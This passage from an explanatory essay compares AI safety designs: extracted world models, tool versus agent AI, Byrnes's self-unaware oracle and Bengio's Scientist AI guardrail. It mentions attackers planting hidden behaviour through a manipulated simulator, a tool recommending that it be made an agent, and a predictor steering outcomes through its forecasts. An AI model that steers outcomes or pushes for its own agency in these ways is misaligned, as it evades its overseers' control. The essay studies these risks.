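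One failure can happen without an attacker. A clean-up script refers to a folder by a name that most systems of a certain type define. The world model predicts a harmless result, as if the name were defined. On the real machine the name isn't defined, and the script deletes system files.

Better training could fix some of these errors but not all. Some programs have to be run to find out how long they will take. Others depend on chance, while the model predicts a single outcome. The model also can't reflect changes made to a machine after training ended. These limits apply to any frozen agent, including the delivery robot, which will keep predicting a clear corridor after builders put up a wall.

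Attackers can exploit the errors by arranging situations that a model predicts badly. They can also interfere during training. Imgrund and colleagues cite work in which attackers planted hidden behaviour in a robot's policy by manipulating the simulator it learned in. Someone questioning an extracted world model has some protection because they write the queries themselves, but they lose it once they paste in documents or camera images from strangers. A model with a long memory can also leak information, because its record of past events may still contain a password that a user has deleted from the machine.

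People can guard against some of this by testing the model on questions with known answers and trying its advice on a small scale first. They should be most careful with unusual actions of the kind MuZero's model predicted worst, because an attacker would look for the same weaknesses. A frozen world model doesn't get feedback when a plan fails, as an intact agent would, so it repeats its mistake until someone notices.

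### Someone can attach a new planner

People have strong reasons to put a planner back. By adding a search program or running RL inside the extracted model, they could once again have an agent, one that pursues whatever goal they choose.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2012 that AI could stay in a "tool mode". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result. Since most software keeps calculation separate from action, Karnofsky expected that developers could leave out the action.

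Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't want to limit AIs to answering questions. The first reason is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed unless the supervisor is removed. Supervisors also become less useful as the software improves. For some years, people working with chess programs played better than programs alone, but by around 2007 these teams were increasingly losing games through human mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square.

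The other reason concerns intelligence. An agent can help itself learn by choosing which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also decline to act, so in principle it can do whatever a tool does. Gwern admits that this argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

A tool may even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the available resources. The AI itself is one of the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without any wish to be free, just by estimating accurately which plan would work.

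Commercial practice has largely borne out Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. But a developer who wants an agent and already has one can leave its planner on. Switching it off creates a new risk mainly when developers share the extracted model because they consider it harmless. To make it an agent again, the recipients would still need to, for example, train a new policy inside it. Developers who expect this can keep the extracted model on their own servers and limit queries, as they would with a complete agent.

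### Byrnes's oracle

Instead of removing a planner, developers could avoid training one. In 2019, Byrnes hoped to build such a system by self-supervised learning alone and use ordinary software to turn questions into requests for predictions. To find a cancer treatment, people would ask for the most probable story in which somebody discovers a cure. If scientists in the story combined two existing therapies, people would try that combination.

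In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes wanted the system's world model to contain no concept of itself. The system might know from the news that a laboratory was running an AI on a certain computer, but it would never conclude "that is me". It wouldn't know that its outputs affect anything, so it couldn't plan to use them.

One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably solve the problem of agency but said nobody knew how to build one. A system can predict the world better if it represents anything that affects the world, including itself. Another commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from data about its users. The stripped data met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow a record down to about three people. Hiding a system's own traces from it could be just as difficult. Byrnes conceded that one of the post's main examples was wrong.

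Other errors would remain even if the agent were safe from self-knowledge. Byrnes imagined asking for a story in which cancer disappears and getting one that leaves out the plague that wiped out humanity. Follow-up questions about side effects might catch this, if people thought to ask them.

In *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (2021), Byrnes gave up on the oracle because of doubts about its abilities. Byrnes no longer expected a purely self-supervised system to be capable enough to help solve AI alignment, or capable enough that people would agree never to build anything stronger. Byrnes believed that answering hard questions takes RL, which was also the reason for Byrnes's later doubts about discovery. Byrnes thought the same objection applied to microscope AI, but wasn't certain. Someone's recent argument for pure prediction had left Byrnes mostly confused.

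### Scientist AI

Bengio's 2025 proposal shares Byrnes's original aim but accepts that the system may model itself. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts: the means to affect the world, goals, and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two and increasing the third.

The central component is a predictor that takes a question y and a context x and estimates P(y | x, data), the probability that y is true given x and all its training data. A second component proposes intermediate statements, similar to written reasoning, and the predictor estimates the probability of each one. Separate code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

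The rule uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. An answer that raises the chance from 1% to 1.05% adds about 0.05 to the log-odds and passes. But if a hundred such answers built on each other, they would add about 5 and raise the chance of harm to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that harmless-looking releases can add up, and leave it to whoever builds the system to control the total.

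The main safeguard is that developers must never reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on the consequences of its answers, though they may train it to foresee those consequences. The predictor should therefore have no incentive to influence them. The training data also stays fixed during a run, which removes the feedback loop in Byrnes's solar cell example.

Bengio and colleagues support this with a theorem. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

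probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Neither can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

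The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the errors are treated as independent, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that hadn't learned how gradual pressure wears a person down might misjudge nearly all the replies. The share of such predictors could then be close to 1%.

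A small C depends on the rule against rewarding consequences, and the paper's formal version of that rule has gaps. In one example, a number moves left or right at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. A predictor that satisfies the definition must treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

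The latest results, in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), are theoretical. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no finished procedure for it, and it leaves testing the main assumptions to future work. It also excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor from its argument.

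Critics have attacked both the safety and the usefulness of the design. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a discussion of the 2025 proposal, expects any sufficiently powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself. The commenter also thinks that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever the predictor's world model is wrong. The 2026 paper accepts self-prediction and tries to show that harmful patterns of error are rare, so the disagreement is now about how large R and C are.

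*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two further objections. The first is that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might answer that people should build an agent to do it. The second is that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts or makes causal assumptions, and that laboratories whose AI can explore will stay ahead. The argument about causes is too strong if it means the learner itself must act. V-JEPA 2 learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from recordings, without choosing any of the movements, and a predictor could learn from clinical trials in the same way. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, auditable code handle creative work such as proposing experiments. This keeps planning out of the predictor but brings it back into the system as a whole.

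### Removing a planner or never training one

The two approaches expose people to different risks:

| | Switch planning off afterwards | Never train a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone asks a question | The agent plans and may do harm while it learns | Nothing acts to reach a goal, if the training works as intended |
| Leftover planning | Likely if planning and knowledge share a network | Possible if the model learns to imitate planners |
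| Getting honest answers | Needs decoders or a readable world model, so ELK applies in full | Scientist AI aims to answer factual questions in words, which solves ELK only in part |
| Available knowledge | Includes what the agent found out by trying things | Limited to what the data supports |
| Errors, tampering and new planners | All remain | All remain |
| Readiness | Agents exist, but nobody has run the full experiment | Scientist AI doesn't yet exist at the scale of leading models |

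For a developer starting from scratch, never training a planner looks safer, because nobody has to find and remove one later. But this limits what the system can learn, and it is expensive. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, LawZero has raised about $35 million and would need billions to build a model on the scale of the leading ones. For agents that companies have already trained, switching planning off is the only one of these two options left.

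The approaches could also work together. LawZero first wants to use its predictor as a guardrail that checks other AI systems, and the predictor could check the answers of an agent without a planner. This would help most if the two systems had learned from different data. If both had learned the same false claim from the same source, the predictor would miss the agent's mistake.
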